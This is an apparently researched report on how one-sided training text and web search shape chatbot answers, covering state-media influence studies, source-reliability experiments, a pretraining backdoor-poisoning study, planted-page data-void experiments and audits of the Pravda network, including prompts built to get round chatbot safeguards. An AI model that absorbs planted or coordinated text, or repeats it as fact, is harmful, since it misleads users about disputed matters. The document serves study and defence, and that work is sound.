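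The tester then rewords the questions in neutral language, in the campaign's vocabulary and in the company's. In two studies, rewording made little difference to answers about ordinary facts. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect in 104 comparisons. In Pan and colleagues' test, describing a subject instead of naming it changed the rate of complete answers by an average of 0.65 percentage points. So if the answer about the quarry changes sharply with the wording, the model probably either has no settled answer or is being influenced by a loaded word such as "poisoned". Reversed questions, such as "Which quarry blasted on 61 days?", are less useful because models often fail them even when they can answer the original question.

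Finally, the tester looks for each answer in the mapped pages:

| Answers over repeated attempts | Where the detail appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep changing | Nowhere | Invention |
| Stay the same | Only in one side's pages | Repetition of that side |
| Stay the same | In an independent source | Recall of independent text, or of a copy |
| Stay the same | Nowhere | A habitual guess, or a page missing from the map |
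| Model declines | Anywhere or nowhere | Unclear without further questions |

### How far to trust the test

There is better evidence that this test can detect invented claims than that it can detect claims repeated from one-sided text. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which inconsistent answers to related questions helped to detect invention. One-sided text plausibly leads to stable answers, because repetition makes a model more likely to produce a statement, but Pan and colleagues did not report whether models gave the same account on repeated attempts. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this test separately and on neutral facts, and apparently no one has tried the whole test on disputes with a mapped record.

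A model can give the same answer every time and still be guessing. It might answer "January 1" for any birthday it hasn't learned, and Badhe and colleagues warn that post-training can push models towards generic responses. One check is to ask the same questions about an invented quarry in an invented town. If the model names blasting as the cause there too, its answer about the real quarry may reflect only general associations with quarries.

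A model whose answers change may still have stored the press release but be unable to recall it from an ordinary question. In Calderon and colleagues' storage test, the tester pastes in the opening of the press release, stops just before the number of blasting days, and asks the model to continue. If the model writes "61" in several attempts, the press release was very probably in its training data, but failing the test doesn't rule that out.

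Tests should run models with reasoning both on and off. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for two very small models. Reasoning sometimes led a model to treat one account as the consensus and drop the other. Trying several models also helps. Taking the best answer from any of the 32 models raised complete recall from 52.4% to 81.2%, but no model gave both accounts on the remaining 18.8% of questions.

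A model may mention the campaign's accusation in all eight attempts and the county's water test in none, either because it never learned about the test or because it left the test out as irrelevant. Asking directly whether anyone tested the water can separate these cases, but the question itself suggests that somebody did. If the model also agrees with the made-up claim that the state fined the company, its agreement about the water test is little evidence that it had learned about the test.

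Even a clear result does not show that the press release caused the answer. The model may have learned "61" from a forum post that has since disappeared, or from an independent page that the map missed. To establish the cause, researchers need to run an experiment that adds one-sided text to a model's training data and measure what changes.

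## Measuring how one-sided training text shifts answers

Apparently no one has run such an experiment on a dispute as small as the quarry's. The closest work concerns a much larger advocate, the Chinese state. In *State media control influences large language models*, six linked studies published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced state media from the web into training data and then looked for its effect on answers.

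### State media in the training text

The team started with two collections of articles that it calls "state-coordinated". One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had classed as scripted, meaning that Chinese papers ran them because the central government told them to. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

They compared these articles with the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of cleaned web pages. They counted two documents as a match if the overlap between their five-word sequences scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a low threshold, so two research assistants checked a sample by hand. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying and the other judged that 95% did.

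About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. That is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the term. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate, so widespread copying on the Chinese web doesn't fully explain the higher rates for political terms.

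Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading novels. Most of these pages shared passages with the state's articles, often standard official phrases that had spread across the Chinese internet, rather than reprinting the articles. Someone who looked for the state's wording only on state-run websites would have missed most of it.

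OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the team tested five of the companies' models for memorised phrases. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, and completed the ordinary phrases at the same rate or lower.

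Although official language is repetitive, the state phrases should have been harder to guess than the ordinary ones. When the team counted how many ways each opening continued in CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state ones. The test shows that the models very probably learned from this wording, but not how much state media they retained, because the team deliberately chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

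### Adding state media to a model

To find out whether such text changes answers, researchers would ideally train a large model twice, with and without it. That costs too much, so Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

- scripted newspaper articles;
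- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- ordinary web pages of similar length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated articles.

The researchers then briefly post-trained each version, along with a copy of the original model, on the same set of about 6,700 mostly English instructions. They asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese. For each question, GPT-4o compared the new version's answer with the original's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each model's answer about half the time.

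After 6,400 scripted training examples, the new version gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. Scripted articles, unscripted news and web pages all pushed the answers in the same direction, but scripted articles pushed them furthest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the one trained on unscripted news answered that it was not an autocracy and described a hybrid system.

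The comparison with web pages shows that training on more Chinese text explains only part of the shift. The unscripted articles make it unlikely that news coverage of political topics explains the rest, although the topic categories were broad (such as "business and finance") and the two sets of articles still differed in their details. Answers about five other countries changed much less, so the training hadn't just made the model more positive about governments in general. The same pattern appeared in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

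A bigger problem is that the model was trained on the state's articles last, just before post-training, and models tend to retain recent text best. A commercial developer would mix the same articles in with trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. The 80% is not a reliable prediction of how 6,400 articles would affect ChatGPT. The judge also rated favourability rather than accuracy, and a favourable answer may be correct.

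Training on scripted articles shifted answers most when the questions were in Chinese. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and it had a weaker effect in English. This difference between languages gave the team a way to look for the same influence in commercial models that they could not retrain.

### The same question in two languages

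If state media mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from the Chinese question, chose the more favourable one. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so the result for China was not simply due to GPT-3.5 being more positive about every country in Chinese.

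The team had registered this test in advance. They then used models to judge answers from more systems, and again the answers to questions asked in Chinese about China were usually more favourable. This was the case 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Because a model could be a biased judge, the researchers had people label a sample of the pairs and used those labels to correct the estimates. The corrections hardly changed them.

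Because researchers' questions may not resemble what people really ask, the fifth study used 822 prompts that ChatGPT users had written in Chinese and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The gap between the languages remained. The team estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in its source concerned Chinese politics, and nearly half of those asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, rather than an answer.

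The language comparisons can't rule out the possibility that people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without the influence of state media. The Llama experiment partly addresses this, because web pages without state-coordinated text moved the model less than scripted articles did. But those pages came largely from a censored internet, where much of the criticism is missing. No available collection of text shows what Chinese speakers would have written without state control.

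### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so that one country's media would dominate the text in that language. They measured media control with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. For each country, they asked four models roughly 134 questions about the country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English.

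The less free a country's press, the more often answers in its own language were more favourable than answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but further tests counted against some alternative explanations. When the team asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, so these languages don't produce warmer answers about every government. Comparing with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. So did using five other measures of media freedom and censorship, although the link was weaker for the measure of a government's technical capacity to censor.

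Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is conclusive. Their measure of state-coordinated text misses much of the state's indirect influence, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without such text. They make a good case based on the agreement among all six studies. The case is weakest on the size of the effect in commercial models, which none of the studies can isolate.

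The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated their tests of memorised phrases, Chinese versus English answers, and press freedom on models current in 2026, and published the results on their companion website. Members of the team report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* that GPT-5.5 showed the same link with press freedom across 38 countries. The correlation in the new tests was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the memorised phrases. The team did not repeat the experiment that trained a model on added text, so the direct evidence of cause and effect still comes from two small Llama models.

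### From a state to a campaign group

The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large share of the text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mostly in one country. The quarry campaign meets the first two conditions, but it writes in English and has published thirty pages rather than millions. Its influence would have to come from the lack of other text about the quarry.

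A side study by the same team gives some idea of how models answer when one account is common and another is rare but official. The team collected 1,128 official recommendations for the timing of childhood vaccine doses in 59 countries and asked three models about them in each country's main language. The models gave the American schedule far more often than any other. Where a country's recommendation differed from the American one, they still gave the American timing between 51% and 69% of the time.

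Where the schedules differed, the national one came up more often when the country had a larger share of the language's speakers. The team estimated that GPT-4o would give the correct timing 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time for a country with 98%. No one in this example was running a campaign, and the American schedule is wrong only as an answer about another country. Even so, in most cases the answer gave a more widely published recommendation instead of the health ministry's own, which suggests that models may also overlook a county water test that appears on only one or two pages.

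### When training texts disagree

State media and the rest of the web differ in many ways, so the *Nature* studies can't show which features of a text give it more influence over a model's answers. Smaller experiments with invented facts can show this. For *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues made up 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They then made up a second, conflicting set of facts for each person and wrote the two sets in different styles, such as a newspaper report and a novel, with five wordings of each.

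After training Llama 2 7B on both, they measured which version the model considered more probable. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Style tested | Compared with | Share of facts on which the tested style won |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
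| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The model favoured formal text by a modest margin. The result was about the same when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the question. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, and within one family of models the preference grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models pick up this preference because formal text usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that gave different accounts of made-up people. For some people, additional texts with no named source backed the first group's version more often than the second's. For others, each group's version appeared only once, without any backing. The model still favored the first group's version for these people, and its preference grew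 as the backing for the other people became more lopsided. When the backing was equal, the model showed almost no preference.

The team could also undo the preference for formal text. It vanished when newspapers and novels had equal backing, and reversed when novels had nine times as much as newspapers. All these results come from additional training on artificial biographies, so they may not describe how models form preferences during full pretraining.

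Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested something similar with a stricter design in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless nicknames and trained a model to answer questions about those people. Separate statements in the training text defined the nicknames, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which acted as the name of its source. Definitions from one source always matched the answers to the training questions, and definitions from the other never did.

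Next, the team trained the model on definitions of new nicknames from both sources, without any questions. When it later answered questions, the model relied more on the definitions from the reliable source. Because the source names were random letters, it could only have learned which source was reliable from the earlier stage. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and was first noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

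A source's reputation could even outweigh the evidence. In one variation, each source had a few exceptions, so the reliable one was right 95% of the time. The model then absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. The researchers stress that they used toy data, and they were puzzled that in one test the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source.

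### Does training favour the truth?

True statements may have an advantage of their own because they are more consistent with one another than errors are. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one set of training texts, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

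Measuring the outcome is harder than it looks. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten different errors. The correct answer beats each error by 50% to 5%, yet the model has only reproduced how often right and wrong answers occurred. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors that could have occurred:

share for the correct answer = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible error)]

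A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors, a real but modest preference for the correct answer. Comparing the correct answer with only the error in the training text would have given 77.6%. Smaller models showed no preference on these problems.

The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size in the main tests. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, falling below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In a separate test with models of up to 3 billion parameters, scores stayed close to 50%. The result was the same for Wikipedia text in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

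When the consistent error was more common than the truth, the model usually favoured it, doing so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule and in 90% when 80% did. Krestnikov's models are tiny, and he makes no claims about commercial ones. In the paper's first version, from March 2026, he also argued that training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description. He withdrew that argument in the later version because it depended on comparing the correct answer with a single error at a time.

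### A side that writes formally, consistently and often

The quarry campaign's press release is formal and correctly spelled, and it makes the same claims wherever it appears. Its style should give it a small advantage over a resident's forum post, but not over the county's report or the company's statements, which are just as formal.

Consistency across texts probably matters more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the texts that backed one group of newspapers only reworded the same invented facts, yet they raised that group's standing. Training has no built-in step that checks whether texts agree because their writers verified a claim independently or because they copied each other. If the developer's filters miss the duplicates, 24 reprints of a press release could therefore affect the model as much as 24 independent confirmations. Rewriting the opening paragraph of a reprint may even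 strengthen the effect by giving the model another wording of the claim to learn from.

If models learn which publishers tend to be right, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest, they may also give more weight to a press release reprinted under a local newspaper's name than to the same text on the campaign's website. A model would have difficulty judging the campaign group's own reliability, because there are few other texts to check its claims about the quarry against.

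Krestnikov's results suggest that rumours that contradict each other would do less damage than one well-organised message. But these mechanisms work the same way when the message is true. If the quarry did pollute the wells, the campaign's consistent message would help a model learn the right answer.

These experiments also differ from the quarry dispute because they set two incompatible claims against each other, whereas the county's test contradicts neither the campaign nor the company. A model could learn all three accounts. It is more likely to leave out the county's result than to reject it in favor of a competing claim, and Pan and colleagues' work on incomplete answers is a better guide to that risk than experiments that set true biographies against false ones.

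### Why a trigger is not a belief

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute planted malicious documents in pretraining data. About 250 of them were enough to attack models of every size tested. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so the largest dataset was more than forty times the size of the smallest. This much-discussed result seems to suggest that a few hundred pages can make any model repeat any claim, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

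The documents created a *backdoor*. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and writes documents in which a particular behaviour, for instance gibberish, follows it. A model trained on these documents behaves normally until somebody types the trigger.

A belief, in the loose sense that applies to models, differs from a backdoor. A model that "believes" the quarry polluted the wells would give that answer to many differently worded questions, and would rely on it when answering related ones, such as whether the water is safe to drink. A backdoor needs only one link between an unusual phrase and a response. Ordinary web pages don't contain the phrase, so adding billions of them does little to weaken the link. But pages about the quarry can contradict the campaign, and Krestnikov's results suggest that the proportion on each side then matters a great deal.

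So the 250-document figure can't be used to estimate how many documents it would take to change a model's answer about a dispute. It would take far more for a subject with millions of pages. It might take far fewer for the quarry, because hardly anyone else has written about it. A very obscure name resembles a trigger in that respect, but nobody has measured how many pages it would take, so we can't assume that 24 reprints are too few just because they are fewer than 250.

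### What post-training can correct

Evidence that developers can undo this shift in post-training is limited. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the shift in favour of the Chinese government remained after post-training on English instructions. When the team used the same instructions translated into Chinese, the shift shrank for all three kinds of text but did not disappear. The experiment used a small set of general instructions. Commercial developers do much more post-training, but their models still answered differently in Chinese and English in 2026.

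Post-training can make a model more reticent. In the study of 37 countries, questions about political leaders produced much smaller differences than questions about institutions, and Claude's answers were close to even. The researchers attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. If so, the training hid a slant on questions about leaders but left it in place on questions about institutions.

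A developer could also remove the gap between languages, for example by having the system translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues point out that this would treat only a visible symptom. It would not correct answers about the quarry, because nearly all the text about it is in English, so comparing answers across languages would not reveal the slant.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far a developer can push a model's answers in either direction. In one study, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. DeepSeek's training text, its post-training and the regulations it works under all differ from OpenAI's, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference in answers.

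Changing how models treat different kinds of sources looks more promising. Li and colleagues erased and then reversed a model preference for newspaper style with modest additional training. In principle, a developer could use similar training to make a model rely more on official measurements than on press releases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues see the same possibility, but warn that someone could also use it to make a model trust a bad source. Neither team tried this on real disputes.

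Attribution may be the hardest thing to repair. A developer can train a model to write "the campaign group says" before a contested claim, but the model can only do so correctly if it has retained information about who made the claim. To look for this information, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their model's internal activity to identify which of the two sources had defined a nickname. When the source's name came at the start of the definition, as in their main experiment, the classifier failed, even though the source had affected what the model learned. It succeeded when the nickname came first and the source's name second.

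A model may therefore learn the campaign's explanation for the nitrate without keeping any usable record that it came from the campaign. Post-training can still teach the model to hedge such claims or flag their origin as unknown. To name the source reliably, the model needs access to the page, including its publisher and address, when it writes the answer.

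## Testing answers that use web search

Web search can supply the publisher's name and address, which a model tends to lose in training. A model that fetches the quarry press release from the campaign group's website can see who wrote it. But search also brings in pages that appeared after training ended, and on a question as small as the one about the quarry, a few new pages can make up most of the results.

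### What the reader no longer sees

A page can be missing from an answer's links for several reasons. The model's search queries may miss it, or the search engine may never have crawled the site. Sometimes the system fetches the page but the model ignores it, or uses it without linking to it. The user sees only a few paragraphs and perhaps five links, and can't tell which of these happened.

Guerra and colleagues could count the pages ChatGPT fetched but didn't cite because its interface exposed a log of what it had fetched. They asked it 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of research questions designed to be difficult. Excluding broken pages and pages without text, ChatGPT cited 229 of the pages it fetched and left 9,358 uncited, so readers saw a link to about one page in 42. The proportion is probably higher for easier questions, which need fewer pages. The team reported the exposed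 search data to OpenAI as a vulnerability, so others may not be able to repeat the count.

On the quarry, 24 near-identical headlines on a results page can shrink to "several news outlets report" and two links.

The links also don't list everything the model used. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study that the Global Disinformation Index commissioned, testers questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations, so the testers had to read its answers closely to work out which sources it had used.

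### When one page is all there is

Guerra and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on data voids in chatbots that search the web. They needed subjects that the web didn't cover, so two members of the team made up 90 short claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering all five of Golebiewski and boyd's kinds of void. The other members removed any claims that might do harm or that already had web pages about them. Most of the 56 left were silly. One was that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and another was a definition of "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term with no established meaning.

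For each claim, the team published a single page containing made-up names and figures, so that they could recognise its content in an answer even if the answer didn't link to it. They put 20 pages on an established website more than six years old, 21 on new websites that they had submitted to Google, and the other 15 on new websites that they left for search engines to find.

Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a short question about each claim, with settings matched to what a non-paying user would get. They worded each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical way, which produced 504 answers.

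The planted page appeared in 156 of the answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 used the page's content and linked to it, five used the content without a link, and seven linked to the page without using its content.

| Where the page was | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
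| New website, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the pages on undiscovered sites, which never appeared, the overall share rises to 42.3%.

Choosing a different chatbot gave users little protection. The planted page appeared in 33% of Gemini's answers and 30% of those from each of the other two. The rate varied slightly more with the tone of the question, from 34% for excited questions to 31% for neutral ones and 28% for sceptical ones, but differences of that size could be chance. The team's tests ruled out any effect large enough to double or halve the odds, though not smaller ones. Although the totals were similar, Gemini's planted material came mostly from the established website, while ChatGPT used a new website about as often as the established one.

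The subject made more difference. Planted pages tied to a recent event came up most often, and they came up least often when the question presupposed a conspiracy. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may trigger a model's safeguards, but they didn't test this. Results varied widely even between similar pages on the same established website. All nine answers about green jackets at an AI summit cited the planted page, but only one of nine answers about an invented name for health-data rules did. Testing a single question could therefore be misleading.

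The advantage of recent events also shows up outside experiments. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims.

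### Warnings and wording

An answer that uses a doubtful page can still warn the reader that no other source confirms it. Guerra and colleagues found such a warning in 40 of the 149 answers (26.8%) that used a planted page's content. The question's tone did affect how often warnings appeared. Sceptical questions drew one 41% of the time and excited questions 25%, but neutral questions, which a careful person might think it best to ask, drew one only 16% of the time.

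The 31% includes every answer in which the planted page appeared, even those that cast doubt on it. A more useful figure for readers may be the 109 of 504 answers, about 22%, that repeated the invented material without hedging.

The team also added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, as someone who had heard the story from its promoters might. This produced three to six more successes per model, out of 56 questions. Asking the model to look for newer discussions had a smaller effect, and none on ChatGPT. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with Tripodi's search examples and suggest that asking how the quarry "poisoned" the wells would favour the campaign's pages.

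Guerra and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because a real campaign could publish many pages that seem to confirm one another. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it with multiple pages. The experiment also had no comparison group of well-covered subjects, so it can't show how much a void worsens the answers. Answers varied from day to day, and the team repeated the questions until more than 80% of each model's results matched the previous run, which means almost 20% could still differ. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models tested.

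The 31% figure doesn't apply to the quarry because the invented claims were entirely false and had no competing pages. The quarry record includes four independent pages, and the campaign may well be right.

The table is more useful. None of the 135 answers about claims on undiscovered sites used the planted page. Contrary to what one might expect, the undiscovered page may be the independent one. Most of the press release's reprints would be on news sites that search engines visit every day, while a county government might publish its water test as an attachment deep in a website they rarely visit. However well a model judges sources, it can't use a report that search never returns.

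### Two audits of the Pravda network

The dispute over whether publishers can deliberately steer chatbots has mostly concerned the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, proposed the term "LLM grooming" for the network's apparent purpose. It estimated that the network published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or some 3.6 million a year. The network republishes almost all of this material from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, reports that the French government agency Viginum found that links to the network's sites had been systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles.

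Hardly anyone reads these sites. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, and the American Sunlight Project inferred that the articles were meant for machines. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a contractor paid by the article would produce much the same kind of site. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, boasted to Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI", which suggests he hoped to influence AI models but doesn't show that he succeeded.

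In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, announced that the plan was working. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to the full text, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reposted, NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked the chatbots about each one in three ways. An "innocent" question sought information, a "leading" one assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 48% debunked the claim and 18% gave no real response. Fifty-six answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim.

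Seven months later, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) at the universities of Manchester and Bern came to a very different conclusion. They put 13 questions to four chatbots. Five questions came from NewsGuard, and three concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) confirmed the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network.

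| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tests run in April) |
| Chatbots | 10, with no separate results | 4, with separate results |
| Questions | 15 claims, each asked in 3 ways | 13 questions, each asked 8 times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it, even with a caveat | Confirming it |
| Repeated the claim | 33% | 5% |
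| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The last two rows suggest that the disagreement comes from how the researchers questioned the chatbots and marked the answers. The chatbots in the two audits linked to Pravda at fairly similar rates, even though two of NewsGuard's ten don't show sources at all. But the audits differ greatly in how often the researchers judged that an answer had repeated a falsehood, which depends heavily on the wording of the questions and the rules for marking.

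NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, and marked whether the chatbot confirmed the claim. An answer that reported a claim as unverified could therefore fail NewsGuard's test and pass the other. NewsGuard's total also combines sincere questions with attempts to extract propaganda, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see these claims.

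A single word in a question can greatly affect the answer. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened, and six of ten chatbots explained the reasons for it. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda.

But wording doesn't fully explain the different results. Both teams asked "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" in identical words. Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots said yes and cited the network. In the later audit, only Grok-2 linked to the network, in six of its eight answers. The teams tested different chatbots. Also, by late April NewsGuard's own report and the coverage of it had put corrections online, so the void on this question may have started to fill. When a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried the Azov and Truth Social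 questions again that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer describes this as a quick, anecdotal test.

### What the smaller audit can establish

Alyukov and colleagues repeated each question so often because chatbots' answers vary somewhat at random. But most of the chatbots gave nearly the same result each time, so the 416 answers carry less information than 416 independent answers would. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that all 34 links came from answers to five of the 13 questions. Copilot gave 28 of them, including one in every answer to three of the questions, and Grok-2 gave the other six. The three broad questions produced none. This fits the idea that Pravda links appear only in answers on narrow subjects, but with so few questions, the pattern could be quite different in another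 sample.

Gemini confirmed false claims more often than the other three, accounting for 14 of the 21 cases, yet it never linked to Pravda. It may have taken the claims from other pages, since Pravda only copies what others publish, or it may have guessed. Either way, anyone who measured the network's influence by counting links would have found none in Gemini's answers.

Only four of the 34 answers with a Pravda link used it to support a false claim. The other 30 rejected the claim but handled the source in different ways:

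- ten presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports";
- ten called the claim unverified, often urging caution;
- nine connected the claim with outlets or campaigns that spread disinformation;
- one identified Pravda itself as such an outlet.

Answers that say there are "conflicting reports" matter most for ordinary disputes. They don't endorse the claim, so a grader checking only for falsehoods would pass them, but they present a site that copies propaganda as if it had done some reporting.

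NewsGuard's audit shows that chatbots in early 2025 could fairly easily be led to repeat these claims. Alyukov and colleagues show that four popular chatbots seldom confirmed such claims when asked directly. Neither audit sampled the questions people really ask, and neither can show that an answer changed because of the network's efforts rather than the material it copies.

### Later tests of Russian sources

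If grooming had become a major influence on chatbots, Pravda links should have become more common in their answers. In later tests, these links were rare, while official Russian sources were common.

In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The 300 questions, in five languages, were about Ukraine and NATO. About 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The wording of the question again clearly affected how often state sources appeared, from 11% of answers to neutral questions to 18% when the question leaned towards Russia's view and 24% when it demanded material to support that view.

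These percentages measure citations, and citing a source doesn't make an answer false. For example, an answer can properly cite Russia's foreign ministry for the ministry's own views. More troublingly, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, alongside reputable sources, when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German about Ukrainian war crimes. A filter that blocks RT's own web address would not catch the repost. Similarly, a model that recognises the quarry campaign's website may not recognise the campaign's press release in a local paper.

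The largest test came a year later. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies put 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. They asked in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks and collected 18,263 answers. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. Sources that such states own outright appeared in 17.8% of the Russian answers, 6.6% of the English ones and 1.4% of the Latvian ones, according to the Estonian blog Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026).

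The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. The rest came mostly from state media and institutions that operate openly. Hostile citations did not become more common as the election approached, which would be odd if someone had been running a campaign to influence it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages in each one. The rate in Russian was similar for Sweden's election, at 20.9%. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified state-owned sources as such.

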